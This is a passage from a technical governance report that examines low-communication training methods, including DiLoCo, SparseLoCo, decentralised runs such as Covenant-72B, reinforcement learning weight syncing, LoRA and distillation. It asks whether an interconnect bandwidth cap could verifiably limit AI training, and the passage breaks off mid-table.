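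Two simple strategies are the best available, up to a logarithmic factor. In the first, all the machines stay at the same point and pool their gradients into one accurate step per round. The error from random noise then falls as 1/√(MKR), but the remaining error falls only as 1/R² because the model moves only once per round. In the second, a single machine takes all KR steps and the rest do nothing. The remaining error then falls much faster, as 1/(KR)², but the error from noise falls only as 1/√(KR). No algorithm can guarantee the advantages of both strategies on every convex problem.

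The original DiLoCo experiment used eight replicas, each taking 500 local steps in each of 128 rounds. For this setup, the theory allows a choice between 128 very accurate steps and 64,000 noisy ones. Yet DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, while a single replica taking the same number of steps reached 16.23, so the extra replicas clearly helped even though they rarely communicated.

The theorem is consistent with DiLoCo's results because it concerns the worst possible problem, and language-model training is neither convex nor designed to be difficult. Woodworth and colleagues list ways around their bound. For example, one round of communication is enough for quadratic functions, whose curvature is the same everywhere. A training problem that is close to quadratic near the current weights might therefore need few exchanges, although nobody has shown that this explains DiLoCo's success.

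Theoretical results for local steps are less favorable when replicas train on different kinds of data. *The Limits and Potentials of Local SGD for Distributed Heterogeneous Learning* (2024) proves that pooling gradients is the best strategy under standard assumptions, and that local steps help only under stronger ones. But when Douillard, Feng and colleagues gave each replica a different cluster of texts, the final model was about as good as when they divided the data randomly.

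*Proving the Limited Scalability of Centralized Distributed Optimization* (Tyurin, 2025) gives a bound on compression that is closer to neural network training because it does not assume convexity. The paper considers workers that communicate with a central server and counts the time for data to travel both ways. Adding workers can usefully reduce either the time spent sending a large model or the extra time caused by noisy gradients, but not both. If both directions are equally slow, random sparsification gives no advantage.

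However, Tyurin's proof covers methods that randomly choose which values to send, whereas SparseLoCo sends the largest. Sending the largest works much better: when Sarfi and colleagues sent 3% of values, the loss was 2.70 with the largest values and 2.98 with random ones. The theorem therefore does not limit the method that works best. It does identify a real difficulty, though, because returning the combined update to every replica also reduces SparseLoCo's savings.

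The critical batch size, beyond which larger batches waste computation, sets another kind of limit. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) finds that it depends mainly on the amount of training data and hardly at all on model size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives the fitted relationship:

Critical batch size in tokens = 22.91 × (training tokens)^0.47

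For the 15.6 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives a critical batch size of about 36 million tokens, roughly twice Meta's batch of 16.8 million. Efficient training would then need at least 430,000 sequential steps (original calculation, extrapolated far beyond the runs behind the formula). Ordinary data parallelism needs a full exchange at each of those steps, while DiLoCo keeps updating its weights between exchanges. The critical batch size therefore limits how far a developer can reduce communication by enlarging the batch, but it doesn't set a minimum for communication by other methods.

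If the critical batch size grows with data in this way, the gap between ordinary training and text inference grows about 1.7-fold with each tenfold increase in training computation, instead of doubling as forecast earlier (original calculation).

No proven minimum for communication applies to the training of neural networks, but experiments show where particular methods fail. SparseLoCo works as well with 2-bit values as with 32-bit ones, but at 1 bit its loss jumps from 2.70 to 4.79. Sending only 0.05% of values also harms the model. Even before that point, the savings diminish because each value sent needs a label giving its position. At 3% of values, SparseLoCo uses about 8.6 bits for each value it sends, and only two of them hold the value itself. At 0.8%, the total rises to about 10.9 bits (original calculations). A different method could fail only at greater compression, or not at all.

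### Which reductions work together

Experiments support two combinations of these methods. Streaming DiLoCo combines infrequent exchange, exchange in fragments, overlap and 4-bit updates. Its developers tested it with two replicas and up to 4 billion weights, and measured the 400-fold reduction at 1 billion weights. SparseLoCo combines infrequent exchange, top-k selection, 2-bit values and error feedback, and was tested with 16 replicas and 2 billion weights. Sarfi and colleagues suggest that SparseLoCo could also exchange the model in fragments, but they did not test this.

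Both combinations achieve less than the 10,000-fold reduction that Scher and Thiergart allow for in their calculations. The table gives the reduction in the size of updates per training step, excluding any extra traffic from combining sparse updates. It includes only controlled comparisons with data parallelism.

| Method | Reduction | Largest scale tested | Quality cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo, Douillard and colleagues (2023) | 500-fold | 400 million weights, 8 replicas; full comparison at 150 million | None: perplexity 15.02 against 15.30 |
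| DiLoCo, Charles and colleagues | 30-fold, and over 100-fold in total with larger batches | 10 billion weights, 4 replicas | Loss 0.2% lower with 2 replicas, 0.3% higher with 4 |
| DiLoCo, Acker and colleagues | About 100-fold in pre-training | 550 million weights, 8 replicas | Loss 0.15 to 0.20 higher; multiple-choice scores near chance after fine-tuning |
| Streaming DiLoCo with 4-bit updates | 400-fold, with an eightfold lower peak from fragments | 4 billion weights, 2 replicas; reduction measured at 1 billion | None in loss at 1 billion weights; mixed benchmark results |
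| SparseLoCo, H = 15 | About 890-fold | 512 million weights, 8 replicas | Loss 2.70 against 2.69 |
| SparseLoCo, H = 50 | About 1,700-fold (calculated) | 2 billion weights, 16 replicas | Loss 2.36 against 2.34 |

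## Large training runs over restricted or slow links

Controlled tests of the strongest combinations of methods have only covered models with up to 4 billion weights, but developers have used similar methods to train much larger models over the internet. Covenant-72B, completed by March 2026, has 72.7 billion weights and scores about as well as some older models of similar size that Meta and others trained in single clusters. However, its training run used links at least a hundred times faster than the cap that Scher and Thiergart suggest, and roughly a thousandth of the computation used to train a frontier model.

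### Early runs

Prime Intellect, a company that develops decentralised training, ran two early demonstrations with DiLoCo. *OpenDiLoCo* (Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann, 2024) trained a model with 1.1 billion weights on four servers in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware, over links of 127 to 935 megabits per second. The servers trained independently for about 67.5 minutes and then spent five minutes averaging their changes, so communication took 6.9% of the time. In tests that also averaged every 500 steps, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 11.14, compared with 10.52 for data parallelism. Averaging every 125 steps lowered DiLoCo's perplexity to 10.76.

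INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-weight model, was trained later in 2024 on 1 trillion tokens, using up to 14 servers with eight H100s each. The servers exchanged 8-bit updates every 100 steps. According to *Covenant-72B*, each exchange took about 8.3 minutes and followed 38 minutes of training, so exchanges took up about 18% of the total time. The model scored 32.7% on MMLU, compared with 41.7% for Meta's Llama 2 7B, which is smaller but was trained on twice as many tokens.

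### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI opened its run to anyone who could supply a server with at least eight B200 chips. At least 70 participants contributed, with an average of 16.9 in each round. The organisers did not know or vet them, so a validator tested whether each submitted update improved the model, chose up to 20 updates per round, and rewarded contributors through a blockchain.

Each server held a complete replica and used SparseLoCo, which sends only the largest changes. A round began with 30 steps of local training, which took 20 minutes. Each server then uploaded its update to cloud storage and downloaded the updates that the validator had selected from the other servers.

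*Covenant-72B* reports a compression factor of 146. SparseLoCo sent 64 of every 4,096 values, with 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. One update is therefore about 2 GB, compared with 291 GB for the full set of changes at 32 bits each. The factor is 73 when compared with 16-bit gradients, the baseline in the earlier calculations. Since the servers communicated only once every 30 steps, each one sent about 2,200 times less data than if it had sent 16-bit gradients at every step. Each server received only about 115 times less data, because it had to fetch up to 19 updates from others (original calculations).

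Over a full round, a server sent an average of 1.6 MB per second and received up to 30 MB per second. If its eight chips had processed prompts as efficiently as they trained, they would have processed about 59 KB of text per second. Outgoing training traffic was about 27 times that rate, and incoming traffic was up to about 500 times that rate (original calculations). For ordinary training of this model with the same batch per server, the formula P/(3B) gives a ratio of about 62,000.

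The reported communication time is hard to reconcile with the stated link speeds. *Covenant-72B* assumes that each server downloads at no more than 500 megabits per second and uploads at no more than 110. It reports that communication averaged 70 seconds per round, which leaves 94.5% of the time for computing. At those speeds, uploading 2 GB takes almost two and a half minutes, and downloading 19 such updates takes about ten minutes. Some links may have been faster than the stated limits, or some transfers may have fallen outside the measured period. If the limits are right and the servers did not compute during the transfers, they spent only 60 to 67% of their time computing (original calculations).

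The table compares the finished model with two models of similar size, each trained in a single cluster. LLM360 K2 is an open research model, and Llama 2 70B dates from 2023. The computation estimates use six operations per weight per token.

| | Covenant-72B | LLM360 K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 72.7 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion |
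| Operations (calculated) | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 56.8% | 53.8% | 57.4% |
| MMLU (academic questions) | 67.1% | 65.5% | 65.6% |
| HellaSwag (everyday reasoning) | 80.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9% | 76.4% | 80.4% |

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge the comparison is not fully controlled, because the models differ in their data and training recipes. Covenant-72B's lead on MMLU depends on a short final phase of training on higher-quality data, about a quarter of it instructions. Before that phase, it scored 62.5%, below both other models. The scores show that slow links did not ruin the model, but they are not enough to detect a loss of a few percent.

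Covenant-72B also learned from fine-tuning. Its chat version solved 63.9% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, between Llama 2 70B's 52.2% and K2's 79.0%. Acker and colleagues suspected after a small experiment that local training generally leaves a model unable to learn in later stages, and this result counts against that idea.

Other large runs have gone less well. Consilience, an unfinished Nous Research project, trained a model with 40 billion weights over the internet using another compression method. After 1.2 trillion tokens, the published version scored 24.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing.

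### A pipeline across home computers

Every participant in the Covenant-72B run had to hold the whole model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-weight model that the developers divided into a pipeline of seven stages, giving each machine only one. Over 40 days, 330 contributed machines, most with consumer graphics cards, trained it on 500 billion tokens. Machines joined the run 669 times and left 607 times.

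The machines compressed the activations passing between stages by about a hundredfold. Copies of the same stage also averaged a small fraction of their weights in the background, so they never had to wait for one another. The system processed about 170,000 tokens per second and produced 63% as much output per unit of available computing power as a conventional H100 cluster. Its final loss was close to that of a centrally trained reference model.

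Pluralis-8B used about a twentieth of Covenant-72B's computation (original calculation), but it tested the harder case of compressing activations instead of weight updates. The run indicates that hundredfold compression can work for a model with 8.6 billion weights, and that a pod too small to hold a replica can take part in training.

### Google's Decoupled DiLoCo

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes community projects on the internet from large technology companies' runs across dispersed clusters. The companies have different reasons to train across several sites. One is that a single site may not be able to obtain enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, although it expects developers to build individual sites of several gigawatts first.

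Another motive is to tolerate hardware failures, which is the main aim of Decoupled DiLoCo, published by Google in April 2026. In ordinary training, one failed chip can halt the entire run. Decoupled DiLoCo divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model. The system splits the weights into 24 fragments, and at every step each learner sends one fragment to a central "syncer" and receives an updated one. The syncer waits for a minimum number of learners, allows a short grace period for others, and then proceeds without the rest. A failed learner does not stop the others, and when it returns it can copy recent weights from a healthy one.

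Google tested the method over real long-distance links with a 12-billion-weight model and eight learners in four US regions. The links ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, according to Douillard (2026) in *Decoupled DiLoCo*. Each exchange fitted within the time of one training step, so the learners trained about as fast as they would have in a single data centre. Douillard states that conventional synchronisation was more than 20 times slower. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* puts the difference at 10 to 20 times or more and calls the comparison "somewhat contrived", because the conventional run lacked the extra bandwidth that a company would reserve in practice. The published results for this model cover its training speed but not its quality.

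In Google's simulations of a model with 5 billion weights trained across eight data centres, with one second of computing per step, data parallelism needed 198 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Decoupled DiLoCo with 4-bit updates needed 0.84 gigabits per second, about 236 times less. Exchanging each fragment once every 24 steps, at 4 bits instead of 16, reduces the volume of data by only a factor of 96, and the remaining gain comes mostly from spreading transfers over time (original calculation). A verifier who counts bytes would therefore see a smaller change than the bandwidth figures suggest.

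The hardware failures were simulated too. With 1.2 million simulated chips, each failing about once a year, Decoupled DiLoCo would spend 88% of its time on useful training. Douillard compares this with 27% for ordinary data parallelism, but a stronger baseline in the paper, which can continue with fewer chips, reaches 58%.

Google measured quality on models it actually trained. The largest, with 9 billion weights, averaged 68.0% on text benchmarks and 55.3% on image benchmarks, compared with 67.8% and 56.2% for data parallelism. Google also fine-tuned models with 5 billion weights after 1 trillion tokens of pre-training. The DiLoCo model scored 35.4% on GSM8K and 18.6% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The conventional model scored 23.8% and 21.4%. This is a better test of fine-tuning than Acker and colleagues' experiment because the two models were about equally good beforehand. The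 results show no general collapse after fine-tuning.

If companies adopt such methods for reliability, gradient traffic may fall about a hundredfold even in data centres with fast links and no cap. Verifiers could then no longer assume that large-scale training typically produces heavy traffic at every step.

### How slow the links were

The table covers the runs over real links. For Decoupled DiLoCo, it leaves out the simulated results.

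| Run | Weights | Sites and hardware | Link speed | Time spent communicating | Quality against central training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDiLoCo | 1.1 billion | 4 servers in 3 countries | 127–935 megabits per second | 6.9% | Perplexity 11.14 against 10.52 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 servers | Internet connections | About 18% | MMLU 9 points below Llama 2 7B; not a controlled test |
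| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | Up to 20 servers per round | 110 up and 500 down (stated limits) | 5.5% reported; probably more at the stated speeds | Similar to older models of its size; not a controlled test |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 330 contributed machines | Hundreds of megabits per second | 63% of central efficiency overall | Loss slightly worse |
| Decoupled DiLoCo | 12 billion | 8 learners in 4 US regions | 2–5 gigabits per second | Almost all hidden behind computing | Nearly equal in separate tests up to 9 billion weights |

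These links are slow compared with those inside a data centre, but none of the runs tested training under anything close to Scher and Thiergart's proposed cap of 1 megabit per second. Even the 110-megabit upload limit is over a hundred times higher, and Google's links were 2,000 to 5,000 times as fast as the cap. Most participants also had eight chips or fewer, whereas the cap would apply to a pod of 128.

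### Distance from the frontier

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the largest internet runs used about 1,000 times less computation than Grok 4, a frontier model that xAI released in July 2025. Covenant-72B, which was still in training at the time, falls within the range Epoch AI considered. The computation used in frontier training has been growing about fivefold a year. If that trend continued, the newest models in October 2026 used several thousand times more computation than Covenant-72B (original extrapolation).

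The comparison is similar for computing speed. Epoch AI put Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. The batch sizes and round times that Covenant AI later published imply only about 7 × 10¹⁶, which makes the gap more than 4,000-fold (original calculation). Epoch AI may have used the chips' peak speed instead of the speed they achieved.

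Since 2020, the largest decentralised runs have grown about 20-fold a year. Epoch AI calculates that decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years if both growth rates held. It does not expect this before 2030, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, comparable to the previous generation of frontier models. A network with around $30 billion invested in it, as much as Bitcoin's, could complete a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

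Epoch AI does not regard bandwidth as the main obstacle, although low-communication methods are somewhat less efficient. It infers from Charles and colleagues' results that going from one replica to eight has the same effect as cutting computation by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 replicas would need about six times as much computation as centralized training to reach the same quality.

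Internet projects lag in computation because they have few chips. A company or state under an interconnect limit would already own many, so the gap gives little reason to think such a limit would work. The relevant measure is the bandwidth these runs' methods need, which is low but so far still well above the proposed cap.

### The bandwidth threshold in US export rules

US export controls have limited link speeds directly. The rules of October 2022 restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded both a threshold for processing power and a threshold of 600 GB per second for communication with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 whose links to other chips in the same server ran at 400 GB per second instead of 900. Its processing power for AI was essentially unchanged, and Nvidia could legally sell it in China.

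DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, using 14.8 trillion tokens and about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, seven times as many as Covenant-72B (original calculation). Its engineers adapted the training to the H800's slower links. Avraham and colleagues note that the engineers left out tensor parallelism, which depends most on fast connections within a server, and limited how many servers each token could visit on its way to its experts. The engineers also scheduled much of the remaining communication to run during computation.

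The US Department of Commerce dropped the bandwidth threshold in October 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek released V3. Nvidia had shown that a manufacturer could stay under the threshold by slowing a chip's links while keeping nearly all of the chip's value for training. The revised rules relied on processing power and processing power per unit of chip area, which brought the H800 under the controls. But the same revision included the department's request for training-limiting hardware, so the department had not given up on restricting communication.

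The threshold was much milder than an interconnect limit would be, and it applied to different links. It restricted links inside a server, where training and inference produce similar kinds of traffic, but not the network between servers, so DeepSeek's replicas could still exchange gradients at 50 GB per second per chip. It also cut bandwidth only about twofold, whereas under Scher and Thiergart's cap, a pod training Llama 3.1 405B would have about a millionth of the bandwidth that ordinary gradient exchange requires. DeepSeek's success shows that engineers can work around a mild restriction by rearranging a model, but to train under Scher and Thiergart's cap, they would have to remove nearly all communication between replicas.

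A second US rule also used network speed, but only to decide who had to report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes this rule, an executive order of October 2023 that covered clusters with more than 10²⁰ operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Even Google's links between regions ran at no more than a twentieth of the 100-gigabit threshold, so such a definition could treat the sites of a low-communication run as separate clusters, each possibly below the computing threshold.

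## Training that exchanges few weights or is mostly inference

Compression reduces the data sent in each exchange between replicas, but replicas that train together still have to exchange updates. Changing the kind of training could matter more. If most of the computation is inference, or if training updates only a small part of the model, a limit designed to permit inference may leave most of the work unaffected. Sarbakysh and Moskvin name reinforcement learning and LoRA as methods that might defeat their mechanism. Scher and Thiergart likewise expect that agreements may eventually have to cover inference and post-training.

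### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a checker or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Large systems divide this work between two groups of machines. The generators run the current model to produce attempts. The trainer computes gradients from the scored attempts, updates the weights and sends them to the generators.

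*NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that generation takes over 70% of the running time when tasks involve several rounds of tool use. Meta's speeds for Llama 3.1 405B suggest a similar share. A pod of 128 H100s can train on about 21,000 tokens per second but generates only about 8,000, so one training pod would need about 2.6 generating pods to supply it (original calculation). The share rises if developers discard attempts. In one experiment in *Train High, Ship Low* (Li, Ju and Voigt, 2026), the trainer used only half of the groups of attempts, because the model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all earn the same score.

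Generators don't exchange gradients with one another. They receive tasks and weights, and return attempts:

Weight traffic into a generating pod = size of the weights ÷ time between refreshes

Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 GB at 16 bits per weight. If the trainer refreshed the weights every ten minutes, each generating pod would receive an average of 1.35 GB per second (original calculation). That is about a hundredth of the traffic for ordinary gradient exchange, but about 16,000 times the text traffic of a pod doing inference. This figure assumes that only one copy enters each pod, but vLLM (2026) describes a standard method in which the trainer broadcasts the full weights to every inference worker, even if a worker keeps only an eighth of them.

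The first large decentralised run of this kind was *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which trained a model with 32 billion weights. Prime Intellect's launch announcement invited anyone to contribute hardware. Relay servers passed new weights to the generators, which kept working with slightly older weights in the meantime. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that each refresh moved 62 GB and took 14 minutes on average, which is about 74 MB per second.

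The trainer needs to exchange gradients between pods only if it is larger than one pod. A single pod of 128 H100s could train Llama 3.1 405B alone and supply the generators. In 100 days it would process about 180 billion tokens, just over 1% of the model's pre-training data (original calculation). That is far too little to pre-train such a model, but reinforcement learning starts with a model that already works. At Meta's speeds, a run of this kind would occupy only three or four pods. Unless it discarded most attempts, a larger run would need several training pods, which would have to exchange updates.

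### Sending only the weights that change

The trainer rarely needs to send all the weights. Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion weights and found that about 99% of the weights used by the generators stayed the same after each step.

Rounding explains this. The trainer stores each weight at 32 bits, but the generators use BF16, a 16-bit format that cannot register a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) gives 0.019 as a typical weight, so the smallest change that registers is about 0.00007. One step of reinforcement learning changes a weight by around 0.000003, which is roughly 25 times smaller. The trainer keeps these small changes, and they add up over many steps until the rounded value changes. Sending only the rounded values that changed therefore gives the generators exactly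 the same weights as a full transfer.

This saving depends on small steps. Miahi and Belilovsky found that reinforcement learning became unstable at learning rates not much higher than the usual one, so developers have a reason to keep the steps small. The saving doesn't carry over to pre-training, because pre-training normally takes much larger steps and its replicas exchange gradients, which are almost all non-zero.

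Several groups have built systems that send only the changed weights. *AReaL-DTE* (2026) lists four earlier ones, and *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes another, which sends the position and new value of each changed weight and reduces communication about a hundredfold. *RL over Commodity Networks* (2026) tested the approach on models with 4 to 14 billion weights in up to four regions, and throughput came within 9% of that of an ideal single data centre. For larger models, most figures come from companies that sell or use such systems, in reports such as Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* and Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

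| Model | Full weights | Changed weights per refresh | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.2 GB | 20–35 MB | Hugging Face, run across separate sites |
| 7 billion weights | 14 GB | 140 MB | Miahi and Belilovsky, reference model |
| Qwen3-8B | about 16 GB | about 0.2 GB (calculated from a 79-fold reduction) | *RL over Commodity Networks* |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | about 6 GB | Hugging Face, extrapolated |
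| Checkpoint of about 1 TB | 1,100 GB | 22 GB on average | Fireworks AI, sample set-up |
| Composer 2, 1.04 trillion weights | not stated | "a handful of gigabytes" | Cursor, production run |

A pod generating with Llama 3.1 405B that receives 6 GB every ten minutes would average 10 MB per second, about 120 times the text traffic of inference. For ordinary training, the ratio is 1.5 million.

The saving over a whole run is smaller because systems also send occasional full copies. Fireworks AI reports a 94% reduction (about 17-fold) over 50 steps, although an average set of changes was 50 times smaller than the full model. Two full copies during those steps would explain the difference. Hugging Face's software sends a full copy at every tenth refresh by default. At that rate, Llama 3.1 405B would average 86 GB per refresh instead of 6 GB (original calculations). Hugging Face lists this fixed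 schedule as something it still wants to improve.

Traffic between several training pods is harder to reduce. Miahi and Belilovsky let each trainer take eight steps alone, as in DiLoCo, and then sent only the changes large enough to survive rounding. For a model with 7 billion weights, this cut each exchange from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB, and the results matched DiLoCo's. That is still more than twelve times the 140 MB that each generator received.

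### What a verifier could still see

A generating pod's weights change more often than those of an ordinary inference service. If the trainer took a step every ten minutes, it would produce 288 new versions in the 48 hours between the loading windows that Scher and Thiergart suggest. Miahi and Belilovsky cite a recommendation that generators lag by no more than eight steps, and Li and colleagues found that refreshing a model only every few updates could noticeably harm its training. Occasional loading would therefore not support reinforcement learning in its usual form. A verifier who inspected each load, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest, would also notice that the model was different every time.

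The attempts may also add traffic. Cursor's generators send the trainer a record of which experts processed each token in each mixture-of-experts layer, so that the trainer can use the same ones. Without this step, small numerical differences between the two systems add noise to the gradients. In a model shaped like DeepSeek-V3, the record could take up to about 490 bytes per token, compared with two bytes for the text. At the decode speed that DeepSeek reached, a pod of 128 chips would send up to 115 MB of these records per second before compression (original calculation).

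None of this helps if the entire system fits inside one pod. A traffic limit also wouldn't prevent a developer from generating a very large batch of attempts with each version of the model and rarely updating it. The model would probably learn less from each attempt, and reinforcement learning would become much like producing synthetic data.

### How much reinforcement learning adds

Cursor's programming model, Composer 2, is the clearest published example of large gains from a geographically divided training run. Cursor started from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights, continued pre-training it on code, and then used reinforcement learning to update all the weights. Inference clusters in the United States and Europe had no direct connection to the training cluster and downloaded the weight changes from shared storage after every training step.

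Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, a test made from Cursor's own programming sessions, while Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0%. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, Composer 2 scored 61.7% and Kimi K2.5 scored 47.3%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of software repairs, Cursor measured 73.7% for Composer 2 and 65.1% for Kimi K2.5, but Moonshot AI had reported 73.0% for Kimi K2.5. The gain is therefore large on tasks similar to the training tasks but uncertain on SWE-bench Multilingual.

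Cursor's figures combine the effects of reinforcement learning and continued pre-training, so the gains can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning. In a separate experiment on a smaller model, Cursor gave three copies different amounts of continued pre-training and then the same reinforcement learning. Copies with a lower loss before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. What reinforcement learning can achieve with little communication may therefore depend on gradient exchange during the earlier pre-training.

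Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or mainly makes it more consistent at what it could already sometimes do. If it only improved consistency, the average score would rise but the best of many attempts would not. Cursor found that both rose on its held-out tasks. This is evidence that reinforcement learning does more than improve consistency, though it comes from one company's model and mostly from tasks the company chose.

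*INTELLECT 3 Technical Report* describes a model that similarly depends on earlier training. Its developers applied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to an existing model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, using up to 512 H200 chips.

### LoRA

LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains two narrow matrices beside each large one. Their product is the change to the large matrix. The number of columns in the first narrow matrix, called the rank, limits how complex that change can be. For a square matrix of width d and rank r:

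Saving = d² ÷ (2 × d × r) = d ÷ 2r

A 16,384 by 16,384 matrix contains about 268 million weights. At rank 16, the two added matrices together contain 524,288, or 512 times fewer. Data-parallel replicas exchange gradients only for the added weights, so the communication volume per step falls by the same factor.

The rate falls somewhat less, because LoRA also shortens each step. The chips no longer compute gradients for the fixed weights, which removes about a third of the arithmetic. If all of Llama 3.1 405B had the 512-fold saving, a pod would exchange about 380 MB per second in each direction, roughly 4,500 times the text traffic of inference (original calculation). Exchanging updates once every 100 steps would reduce this to about 4 MB per second if the savings multiplied, but earlier attempts to combine savings show that they may not.

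Whether LoRA can match full training depends on the task. Li and colleagues, summarising work from 2024 and 2025, report that very low ranks are enough for some kinds of reinforcement learning but not for some supervised fine-tuning and continued pre-training. This fits the idea that a score for a whole attempt carries much less information than a large body of text, so training on it requires a simpler change to the weights.

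Their own experiments vary the rank and the amount of data sent. They trained a model with 1.7 billion weights on logic puzzles, while a larger model graded each token the smaller one chose. The trained model solved 83.2% of puzzles within four attempts at rank 64, 82.0% at rank 8, and 78.0% at rank 1. Every version used LoRA, so these results don't show how LoRA compares with full training.

Li and colleagues then kept the rank at 64 and reduced the traffic in another way. Ordinarily, the trainer sends every generator all of the added weights (139.5 MB) after each update. In their system, each generator keeps its own copy of the optimizer's state. The trainer sends only a compressed gradient, and each generator performs the same update as the trainer. With 1.6% of the usual traffic, the model solved 81.6% of puzzles, a drop about as large as the variation between runs.

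That is about 2.2 MB per update. An update took about 15 seconds to compute, so the average would be roughly 150 KB per second, less than twice the text traffic of a 128-chip pod running Llama 3.1 405B (original calculation). The model was small enough to train inside any plausible pod, so this run would not have needed to cross a capped link. The run is evidence that some fine-tuning can proceed with traffic close to that of inference, but it would take a test on a model hundreds of times larger to show that this holds at the scale where a cap is supposed to work.

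### Synthetic data and distillation

A developer can also use one model to write the training data for another, which is ordinary inference. Scher and Thiergart concede that an interconnect limit would not prevent this, and that the limit might do little to slow development if generating data came to account for most of the cost of training.

A pod of 128 H100s running Llama 3.1 405B generates about 690 million tokens a day and sends out only 17 KB of text per second. A hundred such pods would generate about 25 trillion tokens in a year, more than Meta used to train the model (original calculation), without any weights or gradients leaving a pod.

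The new model still has to learn from the data, and the limit applies to that stage if it needs several pods. A small model needs only one pod, which at the speed Meta achieved could train 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens in about 160 days (original calculation). Synthetic data therefore favours small, high-quality models, because the large computation happens in inference and the remaining training fits within one pod.

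Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's predictions, and its traffic depends on how much of each prediction the teacher sends. For Llama's 128,000-entry vocabulary, a full list of probabilities takes up 256 KB per token at 16 bits each, so a teacher reading 40,000 tokens per second would send about 10 GB per second. In Li and colleagues' puzzles, the student needed only one number per token, the teacher's probability for the token the student had chosen. At the same speed, that is about 80 KB per second (original calculations). A limit on traffic could therefore obstruct one form of distillation and barely affect another.

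Regulators have a related problem with compute thresholds. Ansari notes that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have no independent technical means of checking whether developers have used distillation or fine-tuning to get around a threshold. A distilled model's final training run may be small even when producing its teacher model and training data required a great deal of computation.

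A student that only copies its teacher is unlikely to become much better than it. The student can improve more where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics or software, because keeping only the correct ones gives it better examples than the teacher produces on average. A developer can then repeat the process with the improved student as the next teacher.

### Models trained apart and merged

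A developer can also give several pods the same starting model, train each copy on a different subject, and combine the copies at the end. The developer can average their weights or use them as experts in a larger model, with a small added network that directs each token to the appropriate expert.

The pods exchange nothing while they train. Each receives the starting model once and sends its finished weights once. For Llama 3.1 405B, sending 810 GB after 100 days of training averages 94 KB per second over that period, about the same as the text traffic of inference (original calculation). An alarm based on total volume would have difficulty distinguishing the two, although the final transfer would stand out if sent all at once.

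Isolation limits what the copies can learn. A single pod would take about 1.4 million steps in 100 days, far more than the 1,000 local steps at which DiLoCo lost some quality. After that many steps, the copies may differ too much to average well. Keeping them as separate experts avoids averaging, but each expert learns from only its own pod's share of the data. The combined model may know more subjects but reason no better in any of them than one pod's training allows. It also needs further training to send tokens to the right experts. If it is too large for one pod, activations must cross the pod's edge during that training and in later use.

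### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies dispense with gradients. Each machine makes a small random change to the weights, runs the altered model on some tasks and records the score. The next version of the model moves towards the changes that scored well:

New weights = old weights + step size × average of (score × random change)

Each machine can broadcast a seed and its score instead of its random changes to the weights. A seed is the short starting value from which a computer generates random numbers, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. The other machines can therefore reconstruct every change and compute identical new weights.

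If each trial needs 8 bytes for a seed and 4 for a score, 1,000 trials require 12 KB of communication per update, whatever the size of the model. One set of gradients for Llama 3.1 405B is about 68 million times larger (original calculation). The trials use only forward passes, so the computation also resembles inference.

The method can need many trials, because each score measures only the combined effect of one random change to all the weights. A backward pass takes about twice the computation of a forward pass and gives a separate correction for each of the 405 billion weights. In the worst case, the number of trials needed to match a gradient grows in proportion to the number of weights. Fine-tuning may need far fewer trials, because a pre-trained model might improve through changes in relatively few directions. Since the traffic would be negligible in any case, the important thing for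 a verifier to measure is how much more computation the method uses than ordinary training when the model is too large for one pod.

### Which methods can start from nothing

The table uses Llama 3.1 405B and pods of 128 H100s throughout. The traffic figures are calculated one-way averages, except for evolution strategies.

| Method | Main traffic across a pod's edge | Amount | What it starts from |
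|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-training | Gradients | 131 GB per second | Random weights |
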